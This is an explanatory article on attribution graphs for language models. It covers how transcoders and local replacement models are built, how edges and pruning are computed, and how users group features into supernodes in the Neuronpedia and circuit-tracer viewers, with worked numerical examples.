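# Interactive attribution graphs and the hand-grouping of features into supernodes

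## What is an attribution graph?

An attribution graph maps the internal steps a language model took to predict one next word for one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, concepts that were active inside the model while it processed them, and the candidate next words. Each edge is an arrow with a number that gives the direct effect of one node on another.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in its current form in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already worked out the core arithmetic and used it to trace circuits in GPT-2 in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). The work belongs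 to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

A program computes the graph. People then explore it in an interactive viewer, gather related nodes into labelled groups called supernodes, and arrive at a short account of how the model got its answer. How well that account describes the model depends first on what the nodes are. Most of them belong to a substitute that researchers build for the language model, not to the model itself.

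### Tokens, layers and neurons

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". For each token in the prompt, the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to later ones (for instance, from "Dallas" to "is"), and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting values and everything the earlier layers have added.

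After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit for "Austin" compared with the others, the more probable "Austin" is as the next token.

An MLP consists of many neurons, each of which combines the numbers in the residual stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function and writes its output back in a fixed direction. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things. This makes them hard to interpret, so they are poor nodes for a map even though they are the obvious choice. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them.

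Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) partly qualify this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They found that the texts that most strongly activate individual neurons in the open model Gemma 3 4B are about as coherent as the top texts for the learned units that attribution graphs use. Coherence drops noticeably over a neuron's full range of activity, so a label that fits the strongest examples may fit the weaker ones badly.

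### Features and transcoders

Those learned units are features. Each feature is active on few inputs, and those inputs often share something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a step in a calculation. People interpret a feature mainly through examples. A program runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and lists the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most. Sometimes the weights alone are enough to interpret a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues used them to compute which tokens would activate one GPT-2 feature most strongly. The top of the list included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for European, mostly Polish, surnames.

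Features come from a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to imitate the input-output behaviour of a model's MLP layers. Every feature in it has an encoder vector, which fixes the pattern in the residual stream that switches the feature on, and a decoder vector, which fixes what the feature adds to the output once it is on. Write x for the input to an MLP, E for the table of all encoder vectors and D for the table of all decoder vectors. Leaving aside the constant offsets that some versions include, the transcoder computes

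a = f(E·x)  and  ŷ = D·a

where a is the list of feature activations and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's true output y. The function f turns most values into zero. A common choice, JumpReLU, passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds the feature's own threshold and returns zero otherwise. Training penalises the squared difference between ŷ and y and, with this choice of f, also penalises feature activity, so that few features are on at once. The stock of features to choose from is large, often 32 times the length of the input vector or more, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on the open-source library of that name.

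How often a transcoder's features are readable depends on the transcoder and the reader. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder for a 410-million-parameter model, mixed with features of another type so that they did not know which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features, a possible pattern in 8 and no pattern in 1. That is a good rate, but the judges had invented the method and the model was tiny by current standards.

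Two designs are in use. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT) a feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer only. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) a feature also reads from one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer 3, for example, collects contributions from the features of three layers:

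ŷ₃ = D₁→₃·a₁ + D₂→₃·a₂ + D₃→₃·a₃

The extra decoders are there to deal with repetition. A model often amplifies the same information in layer after layer, and a set of PLTs represents each repetition with a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain made entirely of Copenhagen features in the PLT graph, where the CLT graph had only features at layer 1. On a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT. Shorter chains are easier to follow, but they may be too short, as a later example will show.

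CLTs take a lot of compute and memory because the number of decoder vectors grows with the square of the number of layers. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by researchers from five organisations, found that CLTs generally gave better graphs than PLTs even when both had the same number of parameters, but that PLTs were not dramatically worse. Many of the graphs made on open models use PLTs.

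No transcoder reproduces the MLPs completely. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. Newer open CLTs also reproduce the MLPs only partly. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report leaving about 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. When they allowed every layer ten active features per token, the unexplained share was highest in the middle of the network, at over 40% in layers 15 to 19, compared with 5–12% in the first few layers.

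Across 13 public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that about half of the active features in late layers closely match a single neuron in the original network, in both encoder and decoder. The remaining features vary more from one training run to the next. They may still be meaningful, since transcoders detect some things that neurons miss. When the two researchers looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in close to none. Still, it seems that retraining a transcoder would change some of the features available for a graph.

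### Building the local replacement model

Given a trained transcoder, researchers rewrite the language model for one prompt. They first replace the true MLP output y at every layer with the estimate ŷ computed from the transcoder's features, leaving the attention layers unchanged. The result, called the replacement model, is a complete language model that can run without the original. It does not perform very well, because a small error at one layer changes the input to the next, and the errors compound.

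Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model on passages of ordinary text where the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly. They excluded passages where the original was more than 80% confident, since those tend to be trivial. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most probable token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts. The filter makes this test harder than average text would be, but a substitute that gives a different answer half the time is still a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Two further steps remove the discrepancy.

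The method freezes the parts of the computation that the features do not replace. The program runs the original model on the prompt and records how much each attention head drew from each earlier position. It also records the normalisation factors, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream before each part reads it. The rewritten model uses these values as constants. The graph can therefore trace what information moved from "Dallas" to "is", but it does not show why the model moved it there, which is the interesting part on some prompts.

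The other step adds error terms. At each layer and token position, the program subtracts the features' estimate from the true MLP output and puts the difference back as a constant. If one number in the true output is 1.0 and the features supply 0.8, the error term supplies the other 0.2.

The result is the local replacement model, whose activations and logits exactly match the original model's on the prompt it was built for. It is local because the frozen values and error terms are correct only for that prompt. If a word changes, the program has to compute them again.

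### Why direct effects are linear

All this is meant to make the effect of one feature on another a well-defined number. It isn't one in an ordinary network, because doubling the input to an MLP may double its output, quadruple it, or leave it at zero, depending on what else is happening in the network. Dunefsky and colleagues raised this as the main difficulty with sparse autoencoders, an older kind of feature dictionary that describes a layer's activations and leaves the MLPs in place. With these, the measured link between a feature before an MLP and a feature after it changes with the input.

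In the local replacement model, the direct effect of one feature on a later feature is proportional to the strength of the first, because every operation between them is linear. The residual stream adds signals together, attention heads with frozen patterns multiply them by fixed numbers, and normalisation with a frozen factor divides them by a fixed number. The MLPs, which would have distorted the signal, are gone, and any effect that passes through another feature counts as a separate step. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature switches on.

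For this reason, the exact linear relationship is between a feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold applies, and earlier activations.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph draws the local replacement model as a network with four types of node:

- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt, one for each position.
- Feature nodes stand for features that were active. A feature that was active at two token positions gives two nodes.
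- Error nodes stand for what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, one for each layer and position. They have outgoing edges, no incoming ones and no interpretation.
- Output nodes, or logit nodes, stand for candidate next tokens. By default the library of Hanna and colleagues includes the ten most probable tokens, or fewer if fewer already make up 95% of the probability.

Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

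Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source on this prompt and wₛₜ is the virtual weight between the two. The word "virtual" is there because no single parameter of the model holds this number. It is the sum over all the direct routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Within one token position, and leaving attention and normalisation aside, it comes down to multiplying the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector entry by entry and adding up the products. With a CLT, the program first adds together the source's decoder vectors for all the layers that lie before the target. In practice it obtains all the edges into one target with a single backward pass, the operation that training uses to compute gradients, while it holds the nonlinear parts fixed. Edges from embedding and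 error nodes follow the same recipe, except that those nodes have no separate activation, so their own vector takes the place of activation times decoder.

An example with invented numbers shows how the edges add up. Suppose that a feature which promotes the word "Austin" has just three incoming edges:

| Source feature | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
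| "say a capital" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "other large cities" | 2.0 | −0.35 | −0.7 |
| Sum (pre-activation) | | | 2.5 |

The sum, 2.5, is the target's pre-activation. If its threshold is 1.0, the feature is on, with an activation of 2.5. Without the "Texas" feature, the sum falls to 0.5, below the threshold, so the "Austin" feature turns off. A real feature node has far more incoming edges, including some from tokens and error nodes, but its pre-activation is still their sum (plus a constant if the transcoder has offsets). An indirect effect, such as that of "Dallas" on "Austin" through "Texas", appears in the graph as a path of several edges.

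### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

The arithmetic in the table is exact for the local replacement model, but it may not hold for the original language model. The two models' outputs match perfectly because the error terms force them to, so the match doesn't show that the arithmetic carries over. The outputs would match just as well with a useless transcoder whose features never switched on, because the error nodes would make up the whole difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a complicated function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

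A transcoder can need no error terms and still misrepresent how a network computes its answer. Lange and colleagues (2026) show this with a toy experiment in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the pieces of the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, none of its second-layer features switched on. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. A graph built on this CLT would show one step from input to answer, but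 the real network takes two, and removing its second-layer neuron destroys the answer.

The CLT takes this shortcut because of its training penalty. Activating one more feature adds a lot to the penalty, while giving an already active feature a decoder to a later layer adds very little, so the CLT reduces the penalty by moving computation into early layers. A PLT cannot do this because its features write to only one layer. The evidence is less direct for full-sized models, because nobody knows the true circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, Lange and colleagues found that nearly all the positive contributions to the top logit came from features in the first two layers when they used a CLT, but were spread fairly evenly over the layers when they used PLTs. These results cannot both be right about the same model, so researchers treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test the important ones by changing features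 in the running model.

### The size of a graph

Even a short prompt gives a very large graph. With a CLT, about a hundred features are active at each token position across all layers: 88 for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model and 235 for the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At a hundred per token, a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 feature nodes. A feature can affect others in later layers, at its own position or later ones, so there could be roughly a million edges among the features alone. Ameisen and colleagues put the total in the millions for some short prompts. Pruning removes most of these edges, but the graph is still far too dense to read as a printed diagram, so the method depends on software that lets a person open the graph one node at a time.

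## What can a user see and do in the graph viewers?

Anthropic designed the viewer for its own research and published a version of it in March 2025. Hanna and colleagues then built it into circuit-tracer, their open-source library. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, runs circuit-tracer in the browser, so users don't have to install anything. The viewer has much the same four-pane layout in each place.

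### The four panes

The largest pane shows the whole pruned graph. Token positions run from left to right and layers from bottom to top, so the prompt sits along the bottom and the candidate next words are at the top right. Each node is a small mark that the user can hover over or click. According to Ameisen and colleagues, even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so users pick out individual nodes instead of reading the whole pane. A filter lets them hide the less influential nodes.

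When the user clicks a node, a second pane lists the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to. These connections are the graph's edges, sorted by weight. Users do most of their tracing in this pane. For example, a user might start at the output "Austin", click one of its strongest inputs, and repeat until the path reaches a word in the prompt.

A third pane helps the user work out what the selected feature represents. It shows the feature's example passages, the tokens it promotes and suppresses most, and some summary statistics. The passages are grouped into bands by how strongly the feature activates, with a random selection in each band. Hanna and colleagues note that the top band is usually the most informative, but the lower ones let the user check whether a label still fits when the feature is only weakly active. The user can type a label for the feature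 in the same pane.

The last pane shows the subgraph, which contains only the nodes the user has pinned. The viewer draws these as labelled boxes joined by weighted edges, and the user can merge several boxes into a supernode and name it. Here the user reduces a graph of hundreds of nodes to a short explanation. The program supplies the edge weights, but the user chooses which nodes appear, how to group them and what to call the groups.

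### From a prompt to a shared link

To create a graph on Neuronpedia, a user clicks "New Graph", picks a model, types a prompt such as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and clicks "Generate Graph". When the service was new, Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that the graph appeared a few seconds later. An "Advanced" menu contains the generation and pruning settings, which most users can ignore at first.

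The rest is mostly clicking. The documentation for Hanna and colleagues' library gives these commands:

- A click selects a node, and Ctrl+click (Cmd+click on a Mac) pins or unpins it.
- "Edit" changes the label of the selected node.
- Holding G while clicking nodes groups them into a supernode.
- Holding G and clicking the small x beside a supernode ungroups it.
- A click on the text below a supernode changes its name.

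Users can share the result by copying the link from the browser's address bar. The link identifies the computed graph, which is stored on the server, and contains the user's pinned nodes, groups, group names and current filter settings. Anyone who opens the link sees the same subgraph.

One link published by Hanna and colleagues opens a graph for the Dallas prompt, made with Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. The link pins only 26 nodes: the output "Austin", the prompt words "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and 22 feature nodes. Nineteen of the feature nodes belong to five supernodes, with names such as "state", "Texas" and "capital cities / say a capital city". A short code identifies each feature node by layer, feature number and token position. For example, 20_15589_9 means feature 15589 of layer 20 at position 9, the word "Dallas".

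That node is one of six in the "Texas" group. The same feature was also active at the next word, "is", where the person who made the subgraph pinned it but left it out of the group. There may well be a good reason, since a feature can play different roles at different positions, but the link does not include it. The link also does not record which nodes the person looked at and rejected, so anyone checking the subgraph has to go back to the full graph and look at the candidates again.

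Users can also save a subgraph on the site and load it later. The link contains the supernodes in a regular format, so a script can read which features belong to a supernode and change exactly those features in the running model.

### Steering in the browser

Neuronpedia announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) that users could steer the model without a script. The user pins at least one node, clicks "Steer" in the subgraph pane, chooses how much to strengthen or weaken a node or a whole supernode, and reads the model's new continuation.

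Users can also steer with features that were not active on the prompt and so are not in the graph. They click "Add Feature", search for a concept, choose a feature and a token position, and set the strength. When Lin added a California feature to the Dallas prompt, the model output "Sacramento", California's capital. He considers a steering result that agrees with the subgraph to be strong evidence for the explanation, but not proof.

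### Using circuit-tracer directly

Neuronpedia offers only some models and settings, so researchers who need more run the library themselves, in Python or from the command line. The user first loads a language model and its transcoders. One command then computes the graph for a prompt, and another prunes it and writes the files for the viewer. A third starts a server on the user's machine, and the viewer opens in the browser as before.

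An intervention in the library is a list of four numbers that give the layer, the token position, the feature and the value the feature should take. The library returns the new logits and the new activations of all features, so the user can see what changed inside the model as well as in its answer. It can also keep the change in place while the model generates a longer continuation.

By default, the graph explains the most probable next tokens, but the user can have it explain the difference between two logits instead. This is useful for questions such as why a model preferred one answer to another, because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

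The local version lacks the machine-written feature labels that Neuronpedia supplies, so its users have to read the example texts and write labels themselves, or bring in labels from elsewhere.

### Who released what

The viewer that Anthropic published in March 2025 was for reading finished graphs. Readers could click through the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they could not make new ones because neither the model nor its transcoder was public. Ameisen and colleagues released the viewer's code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it. The viewer was a simplified version of their internal tool, a grid of panels that researchers could rearrange and that could show dozens or thousands of features at once.

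This changed on 29 May 2025 with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer in the Anthropic Fellows programme, mentored by two of the method's inventors. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the hosted version. For the first time, anyone could trace their own prompt on an open model. Circuit-tracer needs only a single prompt, while earlier open-source software for tracing features required a set of prompts and a measure of success. The earlier software had also been used only on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

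People took up the tool quickly. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by mid-June, according to Lin, and more than 7,000 by August. Neuronpedia has not given a newer figure in its later updates on the tool. These totals count generated graphs, whether or not anyone went on to study, group or test them.

In June the site also accepted graphs made with other software or other models. The uploader must convert the graph to a standard file format, which Neuronpedia based on Anthropic's, and a checker on the site reports missing or faulty fields. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire uploaded a GPT-2 graph, and the research group EleutherAI uploaded one for a four-layer model. Neuronpedia also hosts the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs from Anthropic's papers. Users can pin and group nodes in an uploaded graph as they would in one of their own.

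The August 2025 update added steering and a second model, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba. Qwen3-4B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Lin suggested comparing the written reasoning with the internal steps. This was hard at first because prompts could have at most 64 tokens and steering did not yet work for this model. In one featured Qwen graph, the user's question, "What is your name?", takes up 5 tokens, but the chat formatting, two short sentences of reasoning and the start of the answer bring the prompt to 33, about half the limit. Wide graphs were also hard to read, so Lin added an "Expand" button for prompts longer than 16 tokens, which spreads the graph out and lets the user scroll sideways.

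Neuronpedia added steering for Qwen3-4B in November 2025, along with other changes described in its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Users could now zoom in on the subgraph, edit a prompt and trace it again with a "Remix" button, and download a graph with its labels. The viewer also began to show two scores below the subgraph, which measure how much of the computation runs through features and how much through error nodes.

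For Gemma-2 2B, "Remix" also lets the user switch between a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the same prompt. This is probably the most useful of the November additions, because Lange and colleagues found that the two designs can lead to very different accounts of how this model works. A user can now check in about a minute whether an explanation holds under both.

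The 2026 updates mostly extended the tools to more models. In January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that circuit-tracer could work with any model in the widely used Transformers library if the user writes a short file that maps the model's parts. Neuronpedia added Google's Gemma 3 models at the same time.

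*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) presented graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with attention nodes, which the viewer draws as triangles. OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, developed these graphs to show why the model moved information from one word to another. The post also introduced a tool by Michael Kenney that loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format and searches it for recurring patterns of connection. The common file format is starting to prove useful, because a program written for one graph works on all of them.

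In August, *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) described interp-engine, new software that now runs the computations for Neuronpedia's tools, including circuit tracing. Lin wrote that its speed allows larger models, more tokens and more requests per user, but he gave no new token limit for graphs. Neuronpedia still features the circuit tracer on its home page. The menu on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists the tool's last update as April 2026, and most of the site's releases since then have been other kinds of tools.

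Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and several others fund Neuronpedia. The people who invented the method, wrote the open library and host the public viewer have therefore worked closely together from the start.

### Models and hardware

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, so in practice the choice of models depends on which transcoders researchers have already published. The library's documentation and Decode Research's *Releases*, the version history of circuit-tracer, list the following models as of version 0.5.0 (April 2026). A dash means Neuronpedia's updates do not mention graph generation for the model.

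| Model | Available transcoders | Graphs on Neuronpedia since |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | PLT and CLT | May 2025 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | PLT and CLT | – |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | PLT | August 2025 (4B); April 2026 (1.7B, with attention nodes) |
| Gemma-3, 270M to 27B | PLT | January 2026 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | PLT | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | CLT | – |

These models are all small compared with the leading commercial models of 2026. Outsiders can view the published Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs, but they depend on open models of this size to do their own tracing or steering.

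Neuronpedia does the computing on its own machines. The site is meant for a reasonably large screen and shows a simplified page on phones. For local use, Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card (GPU) with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Google's free Colab service offers a GPU with about 15 GB, which is just enough for Gemma-2 2B. The 40 GB figure dates from when the largest supported model had 14 billion parameters. Gemma-3 27B needs more, since its weights alone take up 54 GB at two bytes per parameter.

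The transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps their decoder vectors on disk and loads only those it needs. This brings memory use close to that of the model alone.

Long prompts are the other main demand on computing resources, because the table of direct effects has a row and a column for every active feature and so grows with the square of the prompt's length. By default, the library includes at most 7,500 feature nodes. With a hundred active features per token, a prompt reaches this cap at 75 tokens, or about a paragraph of text.

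Wider transcoders, which have more features, also require more computation. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, by the Google DeepMind team that trained the Gemma 3 transcoders, suggests that people who make attribution graphs may prefer the version with about 16,000 features per layer to the one with 262,000. The larger version allows a richer analysis but can require far more computation, especially on the bigger models. The features a user sees therefore depend partly on the user's hardware.

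### Where the automatic labels come from

When a user hovers over a feature on Neuronpedia, a short label appears, such as "cities". A language model wrote the label in advance from data about the feature. These labels let users read a new graph within seconds, and they are the first thing most users learn about a node.

Neuronpedia's earlier method gave the labelling model texts in which the feature was strongly active, with the activation at each token, and asked what the texts had in common. This works well for features that respond to something in the text, such as the word "Dallas", but badly for features that prepare the model's next word. Such a feature may be active on words that have nothing in common except what follows them. Researchers call these "say X" features, and they are common in a model's late layers, close to the output.

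Lin gives the example of a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B. The token right after the feature's peak was "8" in every sample, but with the old method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, described the feature as "citation numbers".

The new method, np_max-act-logits, also gives the labelling model a list of the tokens that came immediately after the feature's peak in each text and a list of the tokens whose logits the feature raises most. The model looks for a pattern in these lists. If the next tokens have something in common, it labels the feature "say X", so the label for the feature in layer 20 became "say 8". The instructions also require very short labels and forbid padding such as "tokens related to". The old method had given one feature a partly inaccurate 23-word label, which the new method replaced with "sounds".

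The list of promoted tokens improved the label for feature 5943 of layer 21. The old method had described the feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code, but the tokens it promotes are all cities, and the new label is "cities". In the Dallas subgraph described above, a person placed this feature in the group "capital cities / say a capital city". The human label is more specific because the person knew what the prompt was about. The labelling model is not given the prompt, so its label for a feature is the same in every graph.

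Lin expected that short labels made from lists of single tokens might miss subtler patterns that extend over longer stretches of text, though he had not yet found a case. As of June 2025, he had applied the method only to layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2 2B, the last ten of its 26 layers, where "say X" features matter most. The more abstract features in the middle of a model are harder to label, and a list of tokens will probably help less with them.

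The "say 8" label is based entirely on what came next in the sample texts, because the tokens that this feature promotes most have nothing to do with the number 8. The feature may still lead the model to write "8" through other features in later layers, or it may just tend to be active where an "8" is about to appear. Only an intervention could tell these two cases apart.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels, but generally found human-written labels more reliable. They also found that imperfect labels were good enough to reveal a lot of structure in a graph. It is sensible to use the hover text to guide the search and to read the example passages for any feature that ends up in the subgraph.

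## How is a graph pruned, and what does the threshold remove?

A program removes most of a graph before it appears in the viewer. It scores every node by its effect on the output and keeps only the highest-scoring ones, then does much the same with the edges. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically kept about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The reader can choose only from what remains, so the pruning rule limits which explanations they can find.

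### The algorithm

The program starts from the full table of edge weights and works through six steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight, so that −3 counts as much as 3.
2. Divide each node's incoming weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting table A. Each entry is the share of one node's input that comes from one other node.
3. Add up the effects along paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
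4. Read off each node's influence on every output node from B and average these figures, weighting each output by its probability. The result is the node influence.
5. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones, up to a set share of the total. The default is 80%.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the nodes that remain. Score each edge by multiplying its share from step 2 by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the top edges, up to 98% of the total score by default.

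In step 3, A contains the direct effects, A² the effects along paths of two edges, A³ those along paths of three, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Edges only run forward through the model, so the graph has no loops and the series ends. The formula with the inverse gives the same total in one computation.

The weighting in step 4 matters when the graph has several output nodes. On one wording of the Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44% and "Texas" 4%. A node's influence on "Austin" would then count about eleven times as much as its influence on "Texas".

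Influence is a reasonable basis for ranking nodes, since Ameisen and colleagues found that it predicts the effect of switching off a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output does. However, features that were inactive on the prompt are not in the graph, so they get no score.

On long prompts, some active features don't get a node. To save time, the program can start at the output and work backwards, computing the inputs of the most influential nodes it has found so far and stopping at a fixed number of nodes. Any nodes it hasn't reached by then count as errors. This cap removes nodes before the threshold is applied.

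### A worked example

Take a tiny graph with one output, three features (F1, F2 and F3) and two tokens (E1 and E2).

| Target | Incoming edge weights | Shares after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 from F1, 3 from F2, −1 from F3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| F1 | 3 from E1, 1 from F3 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| F2 | all from E2 | 1.00 |
| F3 | all from E2 | 1.00 |

F1 and F2 affect the output only directly, so their influences are 0.60 and 0.30. F3 has a direct influence of 0.10 and also affects the output through F1, which adds 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, for a total of 0.25.

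Suppose the program ranks only the three features. Their influences add up to 1.15. F1 accounts for 52% of that total, and F1 and F2 together account for 78%. A threshold of 0.8 keeps F1 and F2, and a threshold of 0.7 keeps only F1.

At a threshold of 0.8, the answer appears to come from both tokens, E1 through F1 and E2 through F2. At 0.7, it seems to come from E1 alone, because F1 is the only feature left and E1 is its only remaining source. In the full graph, E2 has more influence than E1 (0.55 versus 0.45), but E2's influence is spread over several weaker routes.

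The result also depends on how the pruning rule treats the node that pushes the running total past the threshold. The pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues keeps nodes as long as the total stays at or below the threshold, which is the rule used above. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan ahead, instead keeps the fewest top nodes whose total reaches the threshold. Under that rule, a threshold of 0.8 keeps all three features and 0.7 keeps F1 and F2. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the two rules differ by about one node, so the difference matters mostly to people reproducing small examples.

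Which nodes go into the ranking matters more. The pseudocode puts every type of node in one list. If the list includes the two tokens, the total rises to 2.15 and F2 is pruned at a threshold of 0.8, even though F2 itself hasn't changed.

### Features that push both ways

F3 opposes the output directly, with a weight of −1, and supports it through F1. If F3 switches off, the output gains 1 because the direct opposition is gone. But F1's input falls from 4 to 3, so its contribution to the output falls from 6 to 4.5 (assuming that F1 stays on). Overall the output loses 0.5, so F3 weakly supports it.

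Taking absolute values adds the two routes together, so none of this is visible in the influence of 0.25. A feature whose effects largely cancel can therefore rank quite high. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead. That would reduce F3's influence to 0.17 and count only its support for the output, which is not obviously better.

Edges keep their signs in the viewer, so a careful reader can still see that F3 pushes both for and against the answer, but only if both of its edges survive pruning. If all three features and both tokens remain after node pruning, the weakest of the seven edges is the one from F3 to the output, with a score of 0.10 out of a total of 2.15, or just under 5%. An edge threshold of 98% keeps this edge, but a threshold of 95%, which Hanna and colleagues use in a code example, removes it. The graph would then show F3 feeding only F1, and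 a reader would conclude that F3 only supports the answer.

This graph is made up, and real ones have many more edges, so such losses matter less in them. But it shows that pruning can change a feature's apparent role as well as remove features. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a multi-organisation report, lists how to identify important suppressive edges as an open question. Lindsey and colleagues note that the graphs explain why a model behaved one way, but not why it didn't behave another way.

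### What does 80% mean?

Ameisen and colleagues write that the thresholds can "very roughly speaking" be read as the percentage of influence on the output that survives pruning. This reading is only approximate because a path counts once at every node it passes through, so the nodes' influences add up to more than 1. In the example, the two tokens together have an influence of exactly 1, and the three features have another 1.15.

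A long chain therefore takes up more of the total than a short one that has the same effect. In a chain like the seven Copenhagen features that per-layer transcoders (PLTs) produced, each feature gets credit for the same signal. These features rank high and use up much of the 80%, which leaves less room for side branches. As a result, the same threshold can remove more minor routes from a PLT graph than from one made with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

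Pruning also tends to remove the early end of a weak path. Along a single chain, influence stays the same or shrinks at each step back from the output, because other inputs join along the way. The node nearest the input token is therefore the first to fall below the threshold, which leaves a feature in the middle of the graph with no visible source. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar problem called chain-breaking, in which one missing feature prevents a path from being traced further back. They consider it a greater risk with PLTs, because PLT chains have more links that can go missing.

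### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's computation runs through nodes that a person can interpret. Both use node influence.

The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that runs through features rather than error nodes. Every path, followed backwards, ends at either a token or an error node, so the score equals the tokens' share of the combined influence of tokens and error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes with more influence.

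A simple chain shows how the completeness and replacement scores differ. Suppose a token feeds a first feature, which feeds a second, which feeds the output, and the two features and the output each get 10% of their input from an error node. Completeness is 0.90, because 90% of each node's input has a known source. Replacement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, because the loss compounds along the path. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as the score that gives more "partial credit".

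They compared the two transcoder designs, each with 10 million features, on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model continues with "telephone".

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLT | 0.78 | 0.37 |

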